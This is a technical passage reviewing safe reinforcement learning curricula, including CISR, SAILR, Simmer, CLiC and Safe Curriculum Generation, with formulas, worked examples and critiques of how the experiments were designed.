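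One conference reviewer of the paper by Turchetta and colleagues objected that this cost is somewhat hidden, because the evaluation begins only after the teacher has finished learning. Another asked whether it would be ethical in a real setting for the first students to fare worse than later ones.

If the 140 students failed about as often during training as those with a fixed funnel, they had between 130 and 490 failures altogether, fewer than a single unprotected student. But the researchers also ran the trained students in the original task without rescues, to give the optimizer a score for each setting. Some of those students will have crashed, and the training figures do not include these crashes.

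The number of crashes could be large. In the final tests, each Lunar Lander student flew for 200,000 steps, and a good landing takes 150 to 250 steps. A student that crashes in a tenth of its landings would therefore crash around 100 times per test. If the tests during tuning were equally long, they caused on the order of 10,000 crashes. Crashes do not matter in a simulator. On real hardware, the designer could instead score students under a protective intervention, as Turchetta and colleagues propose in their general description of CISR. That would avoid the crashes but underestimate how well the students perform.

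The effort of tuning a teacher is easier to justify if the teacher can train many students, or if one tuned in simulation also works on physical machines. The researchers suggest moving from simulation to physical machines but did not try it.

It is also unclear how much the tuning achieved. With two interventions and at most one switch, Lunar Lander has only four possible sequences, and the optimizer tried all four in its initial round. The first reviewer suggested comparing the tuned teacher with one that switches at regular intervals. After the researchers replied, the reviewer was still unsure whether a large share of the possible curricula would have worked well. The published paper does not include the suggested comparison, so a designer who switched from narrow to wide halfway through might have done nearly as well.

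*DeliveryGym* (2026), a simulator in which an agent plans delivery shifts, provides a comparison of this kind, though its curriculum changes the tasks rather than the protection. The adaptive version regularly retests the agent and directs practice at its current weaknesses. After 100 updates, the agent trained this way earned 10 percent more than one trained only on its initial weaknesses and 14 percent more than one trained on randomly chosen targets. All three had the same proportion of targeted practice, so the advantage came from choosing what to practise. The comparison did not test whether the timing of a change in protection matters as much.

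### Where the rescues come from

CISR needs rescues that work every time. Turchetta and colleagues cite systems that stop aircraft from stalling or colliding as evidence that such rescues can exist. One reviewer of their paper called reliable rescue a strong assumption and noted that many of the rescues simply teleport the student to safety. Turchetta and colleagues also stress that the teacher needs no policy for the task and no model of the environment. But the person who designs the triggers must know how danger arises, at least nearby, and the teacher in the experiments used the student's return.

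Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, criticize CISR for not specifying how to construct interventions and for giving no guarantee of performance. Their alternative, SAILR, has a single rule and no stages. It requires a backup policy μ that is safe from the starting state, such as braking. When the agent proposes an action $a$, the program compares the estimated risk of that action with the risk of following the backup, and overrides the agent if

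$$\bar{Q}(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s,\mu) > \eta$$

where η is a small margin. The agent experiences an override as the end of the episode, with a reward of −1, and so learns to avoid it.

Wagener and colleagues prove that the final policy is almost as safe as the backup once the overrides are gone, provided that the risk estimates are sound and the agent has learned its modified task well. They also prove that the lost reward, as a share of the highest possible return, is at most twice the probability that the best policy would trigger an override, plus a term for imperfect learning. Discounting gives early steps more weight in this probability. A fixed rule that would override the best policy in 5 percent of cases could therefore reduce the return by up to 10 percent of the highest possible return. This is a reason to loosen the rule as training goes on, since a rule loose enough never to interfere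 with the best policy avoids this loss.

One experiment by Wagener and colleagues shows that an agent can train without a single violation and still be unsafe once the protection is removed. A simulated two-legged runner had to keep one part of its body within a certain range of heights. A simple rule that predicted the height after the next action prevented every violation during training, but the agent was consistently unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues think the rule sometimes left the agent with no permitted action, so it could not learn to avoid overrides. When they used a program that planned several steps ahead instead, there were still very few violations during training, and the agent was also safe afterwards.

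In *Robot Trains Robot* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm holds a 56-centimetre-tall humanoid by four elastic ropes and follows it as it walks on a treadmill. If the humanoid leans too far or pulls hard to one side, the arm lifts it and starts a new attempt. The humanoid started with a walking policy from simulation and doubled its walking speed after 20 minutes of training on the treadmill.

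During training, the arm also descends by two centimetres over 50,000 steps, until the ropes carry almost no weight. The descent follows a fixed schedule that does not depend on how well the robot is walking. A teacher like the one in CISR could instead lower the arm only when falls become rare, but tuning the teacher on 140 students would be slow with one robot.

### Teachers that adapt to a single student

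Later researchers have mostly avoided training a teacher on earlier students. Sootla and colleagues say this training is the main difference between CISR and their own method, which adjusts a cost limit by rules of thumb during a single run. They add that rescues like those in CISR could improve their method.

In several driving studies, the teacher is instead a trained policy that can take over from the student. In *Knowledge Transfer from Simple to Complex* (2024), the teacher intervenes often at first and becomes more tolerant of the student's choices in the middle and later parts of training. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) also has the teacher and student share control, and it does not need the teacher to perform the task optimally. This makes a suitable teacher easier to find, but a mediocre one rescues the student less reliably than the resets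 in CISR.

In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adjust how much risk the teacher tolerates based on the student's recent record. The student learns to change lanes on a simulated highway. Each step has a safety cost that depends on the gap to nearby vehicles, measured in seconds of travel. The cost is 0 at 1.2 seconds or more and rises to 1 as the gap closes. When the cost exceeds a threshold $h$, the teacher drives for the rest of the episode. The teacher therefore takes over at any gap below 1.2 seconds when $h$ is 0, but only below 0.6 seconds when $h$ is 0.5.

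After each period of training, the program updates the threshold, keeping it between 0 and a fixed maximum:

$$h \leftarrow h + 0.5\,(r^{*} - \hat{r})$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the recent share of steps in which the teacher was driving, and $r^{*}$ is a reference value, which worked best at 5 percent. The threshold rises by 0.02 if the teacher has been driving 1 percent of the time and falls by 0.1 if it has been driving 25 percent of the time. Unlike the sequences in CISR, this rule can tighten the protection again when the student gets worse.

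However, once the student has driven well enough to trigger the first increase, this rule can raise the threshold to its maximum without any further improvement. A higher threshold makes the teacher intervene less even if the student drives exactly as before, and the lower intervention rate then causes the rule to raise the threshold again. Crashes or average safety cost would be a better basis for the decision, because neither falls automatically when the threshold rises.

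The method still did well in simulation. In medium-traffic tests after training, students with the adaptive threshold crashed in 1 percent of episodes, compared with 6 percent for students with a fixed intervention setting. Their average safety cost was 0.11 rather than 0.28, and their reward was slightly higher. Huang and colleagues do not specify the fixed setting, so a better choice might have narrowed the gap. They derive a bound on how far the return can differ from the teacher's while student and teacher share control, but state that it does not guarantee safety.

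The student also outperformed its teacher, which had learned in a simpler environment where it was rewarded only for moving. Both crashed in 1 percent of episodes, but the student earned 47.3 points on average and the teacher 30.4. When Huang and colleagues replaced the simulated traffic with recordings from a real highway in the United States, the student's crash rate rose to 9 percent, compared with 10 to 39 percent for four other methods. The recorded cars could not brake or swerve to avoid the student, so this test was harsher than real traffic in one respect.

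## Experiments that loosen or tighten the cost limit

A cost limit is a single number, so a designer can relax or tighten it without writing a new rule or building another kind of rescue. Simmer, a method from Sootla and colleagues, starts below the final limit and raises it. Its agents incurred less cost while learning than agents trained at a fixed limit. The Cost-Limit Curriculum (CLiC), from Shperberg and colleagues, starts above the final limit and lowers it, and its agents earned more reward afterwards than those trained at a fixed limit.

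### Tracking the remaining budget

Simmer adds one number to the agent's input, the safety budget it has left in the current episode:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - l_t}{\gamma_l}$$

Here $d$ is the cost limit, $l_t$ is the safety cost of step $t$, and $\gamma_l$ is the discount factor for costs. Without discounting, an agent that starts with a budget of 25 and incurs a cost of 3 has 22 left. With a discount factor of 0.99, it has 22.2 left, because later costs count for slightly less. Once the remaining budget falls below zero, it stays there for the rest of the episode, since costs are never negative.

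Sootla and colleagues use the example of a robot with two routes through a hazardous area to explain why this number is needed. Each route keeps within the limit, but the routes cross, and a robot that switches routes at the crossing can exceed it. To choose correctly, the robot has to know how much of the limit it has already used. The machine state of a safeguard solves the same problem for lava and bridges.

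Adding the remaining budget as an input made a large difference by itself. In a task with a limit on average cost, a standard algorithm with this input had almost no violations, while the same algorithm without it had trouble converging on a policy at all. Both used default settings, and Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could have improved the version without the input.

A stricter version requires every episode to stay within the limit. The agent receives a fixed penalty instead of its reward whenever the remaining budget is negative. This resembles the reward rule in PSL, but with a weaker claim that the modified problem matches the strict requirement only as the penalty grows without bound.

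### Two ways to raise the limit

Simmer starts with a low limit and raises it because Sootla and colleagues observed that agents with lower limits had smaller bursts of cost early in training. They suspect that an agent quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe, and that a strict limit at the start reduces the cost incurred while it learns this. The designer lists rising limits, and the agent trains for one *epoch*, a fixed-size batch of experience, before the program checks whether to change the limit.

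A timetable fixed in advance cannot respond when violations increase. The researchers therefore tried two programs that adjust the limit during training. One is a *proportional-integral controller*, a standard device in engineering that reacts to the current error and to the sum of recent errors:

$$e_k = d_k^{\text{ref}} - c_k, \qquad d_{k+1} = d_k + \text{clip}\Big(K_p\,e_k + K_i \sum_{i} e_i,\; -\delta,\; \delta\Big)$$

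In epoch $k$, $d_k^{\text{ref}}$ is the limit on the designer's timetable, $c_k$ is the cost the agent incurred, and $d_k$ is the limit in force. The clip function caps each change at δ in either direction. Suppose the timetable gives a limit of 20 and the agent's cost is 30, an error of −10. With gains of 0.01 and 0.005, the values used in the pendulum experiment below, the controller lowers the limit by 0.15 after the first such epoch and by 0.3 after the fourth in a row. The correction keeps growing while the agent's cost stays above the timetable's limit. When the cost is below the timetable's limit, the controller raises the limit in force.

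The other program is a small Q-learning agent. Its states are the limits on the designer's list, and it can move down one place, stay, or move up one place. It earns these rewards:

| Agent's cost in the last epoch | Move down | Stay | Move up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well above the current limit | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Close to the current limit | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Well below the current limit | −1 | 1 | 2 |

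This scheduler learns when to switch, so it does not need a timetable. One weakness is that moving up and staying earn the same reward when the agent is close to its limit, so the scheduler may raise the limit for an agent that has only just met it.

Sootla and colleagues tested both schedulers on a task in which the agent must swing a pendulum upright. Angles in a band mostly to one side of upright incur a cost, which encourages the agent to swing the pendulum up from the other side. Under the strict requirement, both schedulers substantially reduced the number of episodes over the limit compared with the same algorithm at a fixed limit. The controller did better than the Q-learning scheduler, but it had the advantage of switching times chosen by the designer. The paper shows these results as curves and does not give totals.

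Neither scheduler prevented a burst of violations at the start. The researchers call the burst inevitable for an agent with no model of its surroundings. A lower starting limit shrinks it but does not remove it. They also concede that their adaptive schedulers can be redundant when the limit applies only to average cost, because in simple tasks an agent that can see its remaining budget keeps to such a limit fairly easily.

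### Raising the limit from 10 to 25

For harder tasks, Sootla and colleagues used a plain timetable. Safety Gym is a set of simulations in which a robot drives to a goal, presses a button or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. They raised the limit from 10 to 25 in steps of 5, with 200 epochs between changes. The comparison was with PID Lagrangian, a method that uses feedback control to adjust the price λ on safety cost, at a fixed limit of 25. In each cell below, the figure for Simmer comes first and the figure for the fixed limit second:

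| Robot and task | Final return | Final cost per episode | Cost per 1,000 steps of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 25.2; 26.2 | 24.6; 25.6 | 17.7; 25.1 |
| Point, button | 10.4; 10.5 | 24.4; 24.0 | 18.3; 25.6 |
| Point, push | 10.3; 10.5 | 25.9; 23.6 | 17.7; 22.8 |
| Car, goal | 24.0; 27.5 | 25.3; 22.7 | 17.8; 25.5 |
| Car, button | 1.9; 1.1 | 26.0; 25.0 | 18.1; 25.5 |
| Car, push | 8.0; 6.7 | 17.6; 19.4 | 14.4; 20.1 |

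Simmer reduced the cost incurred during training by 22 to 30 percent in every task, because agents incurred roughly as much cost as they were allowed and Simmer's limits were lower on average. The four limits on its timetable average 17.5 per 1,000-step episode in Safety Gym. In five of the six tasks, Simmer's agents incurred between 17.7 and 18.3 per episode, while most agents with the fixed limit incurred about 25.

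An agent with a fixed limit of 17.5 might therefore have been just as safe during training. A rising limit should still earn the agent more reward, because it can use the full 25 at the end. Sootla and colleagues did not compare the two, so their results do not show how much reward this adds. The final policies trained with a rising limit were not safer than those trained with the fixed limit they did test. Their average cost was higher in four of the six tasks, and in three it slightly exceeded 25.

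The two methods also differed in more than the timetable. Only Simmer's agents could see their remaining budget, and in three tasks the methods used different settings for the controller that adjusts λ. Since the training costs match the timetable so closely, the timetable is probably the main cause of the reduction.

This reduction in cost requires more training. With 53,248 steps per epoch, an agent on this timetable trains for about 32 million steps before it reaches the final limit. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge the loss of sample efficiency and attribute it to learning what is in effect a series of safe policies.

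*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) provides broader evidence that a low limit reduces cost. It compares limits of 5 and 25 for PPOSaute, an algorithm that also tracks the remaining budget. The lower limit reduced average cost in all 22 environments, usually with the same or a lower return. For a simulated four-legged robot, cost fell from 17.5 to 3.9, while return fell only from 2,711 to 2,704. However, agents with the limit of 5 met it in only five of the six tasks that restricted speed and in none of the 16 navigation tasks. A designer who starts with a low limit can expect less cost, but cannot count on the agent staying within that limit.

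### Lowering the limit instead

Shperberg and colleagues designed CLiC for agents that can train where mistakes do little harm and have to meet the final limit only once they are in use. The simplest version of CLiC lowers the limit in a straight line. In episode $b$ of $B$, the limit is

$$d_b = \frac{b}{B}\,d_{\text{final}} + \Big(1-\frac{b}{B}\Big)\,d_{\text{start}}$$

If the limit falls linearly from 75 to 25, it is 50 halfway through training. At the same point, it is about 44 if it follows an exponential curve and about 60 if it follows a cosine curve. If the simulator needs no limit, the designer can run the agent for a few episodes and use the cost it incurs as the starting limit.

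A designer may still want to know the most that such a schedule could cost. For the straight-line version combined with constrained policy optimization (CPO), Shperberg and colleagues derive a bound on the total expected cost over all episodes:

$$\sum_{b=1}^{B} J_c(\pi_b) \;\le\; \frac{B\,(d_{\text{start}} + d_{\text{final}})}{2} \;+\; \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_b}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

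The first part is the number of episodes times the average limit. For 1,000 episodes with the limits above, it is 50,000, compared with 25,000 for a fixed limit of 25. The second part allows for overshooting. It depends on δ (the size of each policy update) and on $\epsilon_b$, which measures how much an update can change expected cost in the worst-affected state.

The second part can easily make the bound useless. With a discount factor of 0.99 and δ at 0.01, it equals 1,400$\epsilon_b$ per episode. If $\epsilon_b$ is 0.01, it adds 14 per episode, for a total of 64,000. If $\epsilon_b$ is 0.1, it adds 140 per episode. When each step costs either 0 or 1, the discounted cost of an episode cannot exceed 100, so the bound then exceeds any cost the agent could incur.

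### One river that needs a loose start and one that punishes it

The river grid described earlier shows the benefit of starting with a loose limit. Agents that trained under the final limit never left the first square. Shperberg and colleagues tested CLiC with two algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian (a widely used method that penalizes safety cost), and all three versions of CLiC found the crossing with both.

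A second grid gave the opposite result. The final limit allows the agent only one step in the water, and a dry path leads around the river to the goal. Agents that trained under this limit from the start found the dry path. Agents with a falling limit learned to wade across while the limit was higher, and kept doing so after it dropped to one. This happened with every version of the schedule and both algorithms.

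Shperberg and colleagues then designed a dynamic version, which lowers the limit only when the agent is ready:

1. The program compares the agent's average return and cost over a recent window of episodes with the averages for the window before. If either has changed by more than 10 percent, the limit stays where it is.
2. If both have settled and the cost is within the limit, the program sets a new limit just below the agent's recent average cost.
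3. If both have settled but the cost is above the limit, the program adds random noise to the policy, to shake the agent out of its habit.

With this version, both algorithms found the dry path in the second grid.

The new limit in the second step is

$$d \leftarrow \max\Big(d_{\text{final}},\; \bar{c} - \frac{\bar{c} - d_{\text{final}}}{B-b}\Big)$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the agent's recent average cost and $B-b$ is the number of episodes left. If an agent with a limit of 75 incurs only 40, with 500 episodes to go, the limit drops at once to 39.97. After that, an agent that keeps spending up to its limit sees only tiny reductions. The formula would bring the limit down to 25 in time if the program applied it in every episode, but the program waits for at least one full window between changes. The limit may therefore still be well above its final value when training ends, in which case the agent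 faces a sudden drop.

### Higher returns in Safety Gym

Shperberg and colleagues tested CLiC on three Safety Gym tasks with the car robot, at a difficulty level that packs the environment with hazards. Each agent trained for ten million steps and had to meet the final limit in the last 5 percent of them. They ran every combination five times. The ranges below cover the three tasks:

| Schedule | Gain in return over PPO-Lagrangian | Gain in return over CPO |
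|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10–300% | 3–30% |
| Straight line | 20–600% | 5–60% |
| Cosine | 20–400% | 10–40% |
| Dynamic | 40–900% | 15–80% |

The largest percentage gains probably reflect very low returns at the fixed limit, since a rise from 1 to 10 is a gain of 900 percent. The exponential schedule added the least cost during training and the cosine schedule the most, as expected from their limits halfway through training. The dynamic schedule incurred about as much cost as the linear schedule and earned the highest return in every task.

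The PPO-Lagrangian agents met the final cost limit with and without CLiC. The CPO agents exceeded it in both cases, so the gains of 15 to 80 percent over CPO come from comparing policies that are all unfit for use. Shperberg and colleagues state that CLiC can produce a safe policy only if the underlying algorithm can. The gains over PPO-Lagrangian are therefore the stronger evidence for the method.

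These experiments don't show whether the limit has to fall gradually. An informative comparison would have been an agent trained under the loose limit for the first 95 percent of training and then switched directly to the final limit.

Whether strict limits make a task harder to learn, which is the idea behind CLiC, also depends on the algorithm. In *OmniPiano* (2026), simulated robot hands play the piano under a limit on motor power. With CPO, the two stricter limits led to less accurate playing than the two looser ones. With another algorithm, CUP, the loosest of the four limits led to the least accurate playing. Each setting had three runs.

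### Other ways to start loose

Both versions of CLiC change one limit for the whole task. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*, loosen the constraint mainly where the agent has already overspent. Their method, ESB-CPO, changes the safety check that CPO makes before each update. For each state, it computes an extra term

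$$\frac{\alpha\,(1-\beta)}{1-\alpha}\,V_c(s)$$

where $V_c(s)$ is the expected future cost from that state. The factor β is 1 while the agent is within its budget, which makes the term zero, and falls towards 0 as the agent overspends. The factor α starts near 1 and falls towards 0 over the course of training. If the expected future cost is 10 and β is 0.5, the term is 45 when α is 0.9, 5 when α is 0.5, and about 0.6 when α is 0.1.

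The term loosens the limit for updates that make the agent less likely to choose actions that lead to such states, and tightens it for updates that make those actions more likely. Early in training, an agent that is learning to get out of these states can therefore still explore widely.

Xu and colleagues tested ESB-CPO on four simulated robots. Its return roughly matched or exceeded that of the best of three other constrained methods, and its cost ended at or very near the limit. The pattern was clearest for a drone that had to fly in a circle without leaving a safe region. At first its return and cost were both close to those of an agent with no constraint, and then the cost fell. In a further test on two of the tasks, the full method had a considerably higher return than plain CPO but also slightly higher costs, so some of the extra return may have come from taking more risk.

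Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, lower the limit in a single step. They first train a policy with PPO-Lagrangian at a limit of 28, then improve it under the final limit of 18 with a method called SIM. SIM labels an episode good if its cost stays within 18 and its reward is high, and bad if its cost exceeds 18 or its reward is low. The policy learns to imitate the good episodes and avoid the bad ones. Starting with the looser limit helps because it produces more high-reward episodes and more unsafe ones to learn from.

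A small example from the paper shows how this can raise the return. A policy chooses among four routes and has an average return of 3.5. Only one route exceeds the cost limit. The policy takes that route a sixth of the time, for a return of 3. If the policy drops it and keeps the others in the same proportions, the average return rises to 3.6 and the cost falls.

In six Safety Gym tasks, SIM earned the highest return of the constrained methods while meeting the limit. Hoang and colleagues varied how long the starting policy trained and found that even one with a third of the usual training led to better results than PPO-Lagrangian alone. They did not report varying the starting limit, so the benefit of 28 over 18 is unknown. They note that SIM fails if the agent rarely produces an episode within the final limit, which is most likely when that limit is very strict.

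Tzannetos and colleagues study a setting in which an episode earns no reward if it exceeds the cost limit, so an untrained agent under a strict limit may never receive any reward to learn from. Before each round of training, their program runs the current policy several times and picks the lowest limit, no lower than the final one, at which the policy still earns a chosen average reward. Suppose that six of ten attempts reach a goal worth 1 point, at costs of 8, 11, 14, 19, 25 and 30, and that the designer asks for an average of 0.3. The limit is then 14, the lowest at which three attempts count. The limit falls as the agent finds lower-cost routes, not on a preset schedule.

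They also used this rule to shorten the reasoning a language model writes before answering math questions, with the length of the answer as the cost. For one question about a discount, the model's working shrank from three sentences to "100\*.7=70". An answer that exceeds the limit during training wastes some computing time but harms nobody. The GPT-2 test of PSL, in which the rules also became stricter, was similarly harmless.

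### Tightening constraints on robot arms

All of these agents learn a task and its limits together, whereas *PACT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts with robot policies that can already do a task but often do it unsafely. These *diffusion policies* start from random noise and refine it step by step into an action. *PACT* aims to make them safer without damaging the robot's skill, and without access to the original training data or a reward for the task. To do this, it tries to reduce costs given by functions that measure unsafe behaviour, such as poking an object or approaching it at the wrong angle.

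Their method, PACT, makes costly actions less likely by an amount that grows over training. If μ is the original policy, the target in round $i$ is

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \mu(a \mid s)\,\exp\big(-\eta_i\,\lambda\,c(s,a)\big)$$

where $c$ is the cost, λ is a fixed weight, and $\eta_i$ rises from 0 to 1. For an action with a weighted cost λ$c$ of 2, the exponential factor is about 0.61 when $\eta_i$ is 0.25 and about 0.14 when it is 1. The robot's policy moves towards each target in turn, using attempts that the robot itself generates. Wu and colleagues prove that the change in an ideal update is at most proportional to the increase in $\eta_i$, so smaller steps keep each new policy closer to the one before.

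In tests of PACT on seven simulated two-armed tasks with four different starting policies, average success rates rose from 27–56 percent to 43–81 percent. The share of attempts that met every safety requirement rose from 32–41 percent to 41–65 percent. Safety and success improved together because a small misplacement often causes both a violation and a failure, for instance when a robot pours water. Safety and task progress also improved in four tasks on real robots, including fitting a heat sink to a graphics card. Even after training, more than a third of the simulated attempts broke a safety requirement.

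PACT compares gradual tightening with full-strength constraints from the start, a comparison the CLiC experiments lack. When Wu and colleagues applied the constraints at full strength from the first round, the robots lost much of their ability to do the task. When the constraints were tightened gradually, both success and safety improved smoothly. An abrupt change can push a robot into situations it has never seen, and without a reward for the task it has no way to recover. Gradual tightening is therefore especially important for these robots, but it may matter less for agents that still receive a reward.

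### Safer training or a better final policy

Simmer and CLiC answer different questions. Sootla and colleagues want as few violations as possible while the agent learns. Shperberg and colleagues want the highest return after training and treat earlier violations as acceptable. The difference is easy to see in what each schedule permits over 1,000 episodes with a final limit of 25:

| Schedule | Total cost permitted | Part above the final limit |
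|---|---|---|
| Rising from 10 to 25 in four equal stages | 17,500 | 0 |
| Fixed at 25 | 25,000 | 0 |
| Falling from 75 to 25 in a straight line | 50,000 | 25,000 |

In a simulator, the extra 25,000 uses only computing time, so a falling limit is reasonable if it leads to a better policy. On a real machine, it could mean thousands of additional collisions, which a higher return afterwards would rarely justify. A designer with both could lower the limit in the simulator and then start below that limit on the machine, but none of these studies tried this.

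Their results cannot show whether loosening or tightening the limit works better on the same problem. Both teams used Safety Gym, but Sootla and colleagues chose its easier level, while Shperberg and colleagues chose one with many more hazards. They also used different algorithms and reported different measures. The density of hazards may matter a good deal, because an agent with a low limit can still get around a few hazards but may never reach the goal if there are many.

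Lowering the limit during training might make training safer in some cases. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports that holding an unskilled agent to the final limit from the start can cause sharp spikes in cost, because the penalty weight λ swings back and forth when the agent is far over the limit. The paper proposes starting the limit at the agent's current cost and lowering it smoothly. Sootla and colleagues, however, found that lower starting limits led to smaller bursts of cost. The algorithms enforce the limit differently, which could explain the disagreement. Simmer's agents can see their remaining budget and adjust within an episode, whereas λ changes only between updates.

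## Experiments that order tasks by how safely the agent can do them

A designer can also keep the safety rule and the cost limit fixed and order the tasks so that the agent meets dangerous settings late in training. Koprulu and colleagues automated this ordering with a method called Safe Curriculum Generation (SCG). Agents trained with SCG had fewer violations during training than agents whose curriculum aimed only at fast learning. Other researchers have ordered tasks by hand, with less consistent results.

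### How the program chooses the next tasks

SCG describes each task by a *context*, a short list of numbers. In the experiments, the context gives the position of a goal and a tolerance, which is how close the agent must come to succeed. The designer specifies an easy mix of tasks to start with and a target mix that the agent must eventually handle. After each round of training, the program picks the next mix $p$ by solving

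$$\min_{p}\; W_2(p,\,p_{\text{target}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} V_r(x) \ge \zeta \;\text{ and }\; V_c(x) \le \tilde{D} & \text{for every task } x \text{ in } p \\ W_2(p,\,p_{\text{success}}) \le \epsilon \end{cases}$$

Here $V_r(x)$ and $V_c(x)$ are the reward and safety cost that the program predicts for the agent on task $x$. The new mix comes as close as possible to the target while including only tasks with a high enough predicted reward and a low enough predicted cost. The last condition keeps the new mix close to $p_{\text{success}}$, the tasks on which the agent has recently done well.

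$W_2$ is the *Wasserstein distance*. If each mix of tasks is a pile of sand spread over a map, the distance measures the least effort needed to reshape one pile into the other:

$$W_2(p,q) = \sqrt{\min \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\, d(x_i,x_j)^2}$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the share of sand that moves from task $x_i$ to task $x_j$, $d$ is the distance between those tasks, and the minimum is over all ways of moving the sand.

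Suppose there are three tasks with goals along a line. The target is to practise only the far goal, and all recent successes are on the near one. The example uses the thresholds from one of Koprulu and colleagues' environments: a reward of at least 0.6, a cost of at most 1, and a step of at most 0.5.

| Goal | Position | Predicted reward | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
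| Middle, on a hazard | 1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Far | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |

Without the cost condition, the program would move some practice to the middle goal. Moving a share $m$ of the practice by one unit gives a distance of $\sqrt{m}$, so the step limit allows 25 percent to move. The distance to the target would then fall from 2 to about 1.8.

The cost condition rules out the middle goal, and the far goal fails the reward condition, so all practice stays on the near goal. If the agent improves until its predicted reward on the far goal reaches 0.6, the program can skip the middle goal. But moving a share $m$ of practice by two units gives a distance of $\sqrt{4m}$, so only 6.25 percent of practice can move at first. A real map has many more possible goals, and the program can usually move practice around a hazard in small steps.

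An untrained agent may not meet either threshold on any task, so SCG builds its set of successful tasks in three phases. It first favors tasks with a lower cost than the median of those already in the set, until that median is below the cost threshold. It then does the same for reward. In the last phase, a task must meet both thresholds to count as a success.

### Why a curriculum built for speed leads into hazards

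SCG extends CURROT, a method published by Klink and colleagues in 2022 that has the reward condition and the step limit but does not account for safety cost. *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that CURROT has an advantage over earlier methods, which had no explicit measure of how similar two tasks are, so their results depended heavily on the form the designer chose for the mix of tasks.

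Goals that are close together on a map can differ greatly in danger. In the safety-maze environment, the agent starts at the bottom left and must eventually reach goals along the top. A hazardous area lies between the start and these goals, and a safe corridor runs up the right side. CURROT moves the goals from the bottom row towards the top, which puts many of them on the hazards. The reward condition does not exclude these hazardous goals, because they are near the start and the agent can earn a high reward by reaching them quickly.

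More practice will not make a task safe if its goal is inside a hazard and the tolerance is too small for the agent to reach it from outside. The final cost limit is zero, so the agent must either break the limit or fail the task. SCG moves most of its goals up the right-hand corridor. It also places some on hazards and walls, but with a tolerance large enough for the agent to reach them from outside.

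### Fewer violations and reliable final policies

Koprulu and colleagues compared the methods in safety-maze and two robot simulations. In safety-goal, a car drives to a goal using distance sensors. In safety-push, the robot must push a box to the goal, and the map includes a dead end where it can get stuck and incur high costs. They used PPO-Lagrangian to train the agents under every method, and ran each method ten times in the maze and five times in each simulation.

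| Method | Condition on each task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SCG | Minimum reward and maximum cost | Zero final cost and the highest median success rate in all three environments |
| CURROT | Minimum reward | Equally good final policies only in the maze, with many violations during training |
| CURROT with a penalty | Minimum for reward minus cost | Equally good median only in the maze, with some failed runs |
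| CURROT for cost alone | Maximum cost | Less reliable final policies |
| No curriculum | None; target tasks from the start | Fewest violations in the maze but among the most elsewhere, with unreliable final policies |

Four other curriculum methods, which ignore cost, generally did worse. Among the methods that learned safe and successful policies, SCG had the least excess cost during training in every environment. In the maze, some other methods had as little excess cost or less, but they did not learn the task reliably, and an agent can have few violations because it avoids hazards by staying away from the goal.

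These totals cover the tasks that the agent practised, which SCG chose partly for their low cost. Koprulu and colleagues also tracked the cost that the agent's policy would have incurred on the target tasks. By that measure, SCG's agents in the maze took the longest to stop exceeding the limit. If training ended early, an agent could therefore have a good safety record from training but still be unsafe on the target tasks.

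In further tests in safety-push, removing the first phase raised excess cost slightly, and several runs ended with unsafe policies. Removing both of the first two phases slowed learning and led to the most excess cost. Removing only the second phase made little difference to safety but slowed learning slightly.

Tightening the cost threshold from 1 to 0.5 reduced excess cost in some runs, but results varied more and several final policies were unsafe. Koprulu and colleagues also searched over several other settings, and their totals for a single training run exclude violations during that search. They state that SCG cannot guarantee a limit on violations, and that it may need several rounds to find safe tasks if the initial ones are dangerous.

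### Small changes to the environment

SCG leaves the hazards in place and moves the goal. *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning* (Toonen and Simão, 2025) instead uses seven hand-designed tasks and changes the position of the hazards between them. Each task adds one difficulty, such as a hazard on the direct route to the goal. The cost limit is 5 in every task, which is too low for the agent to drive through the center of a hazard.

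In the fixed version, the task changes after 10, 20, 40, 100, 300 and 700 epochs of 1,000 steps each. Later tasks get more time because they are harder. Toonen and Simão move the agent on before it has fully mastered a task, partly because an agent too specialized in an easy task might behave unsafely in the next.

The adaptive version moves on after κ successful epochs. An epoch is successful if the agent completes an episode and its expected cost is at most β times the limit. With a limit of 5 and β at 0.8, the agent must keep its expected cost to 4 or less. A β above 1 lets the agent move on while its expected cost is still over the limit.

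In the first experiment, the fifth task was the final one, and agents trained for 1,000 epochs. Toonen and Simão tested six safe-learning algorithms with and without the fixed curriculum. With the curriculum, most algorithms had less excess cost during training and about the same return. Two had a higher final cost with the curriculum, though both were far over the limit either way.

They then compared both curricula with direct training. For PPO-Lagrangian on the three hardest tasks, the adaptive version had the least excess cost, mainly because it reduced the initial burst of cost. Returns were slightly lower with either curriculum. On the hardest task, each version reached the goal within the cost limit in fewer than 30 percent of test episodes, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a curriculum leads to a good final policy there.

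Under the adaptive rule, most PPO-Lagrangian agents reached the hardest task, but many agents trained with two other algorithms did not. A low number of violations is less impressive if the agent never faced the most dangerous setting. A fixed schedule moves every agent to the hardest task, whether or not it is ready. Toonen and Simão suggest designing a better fixed schedule based on when adaptive agents typically move to the next task.

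### Easier levels first

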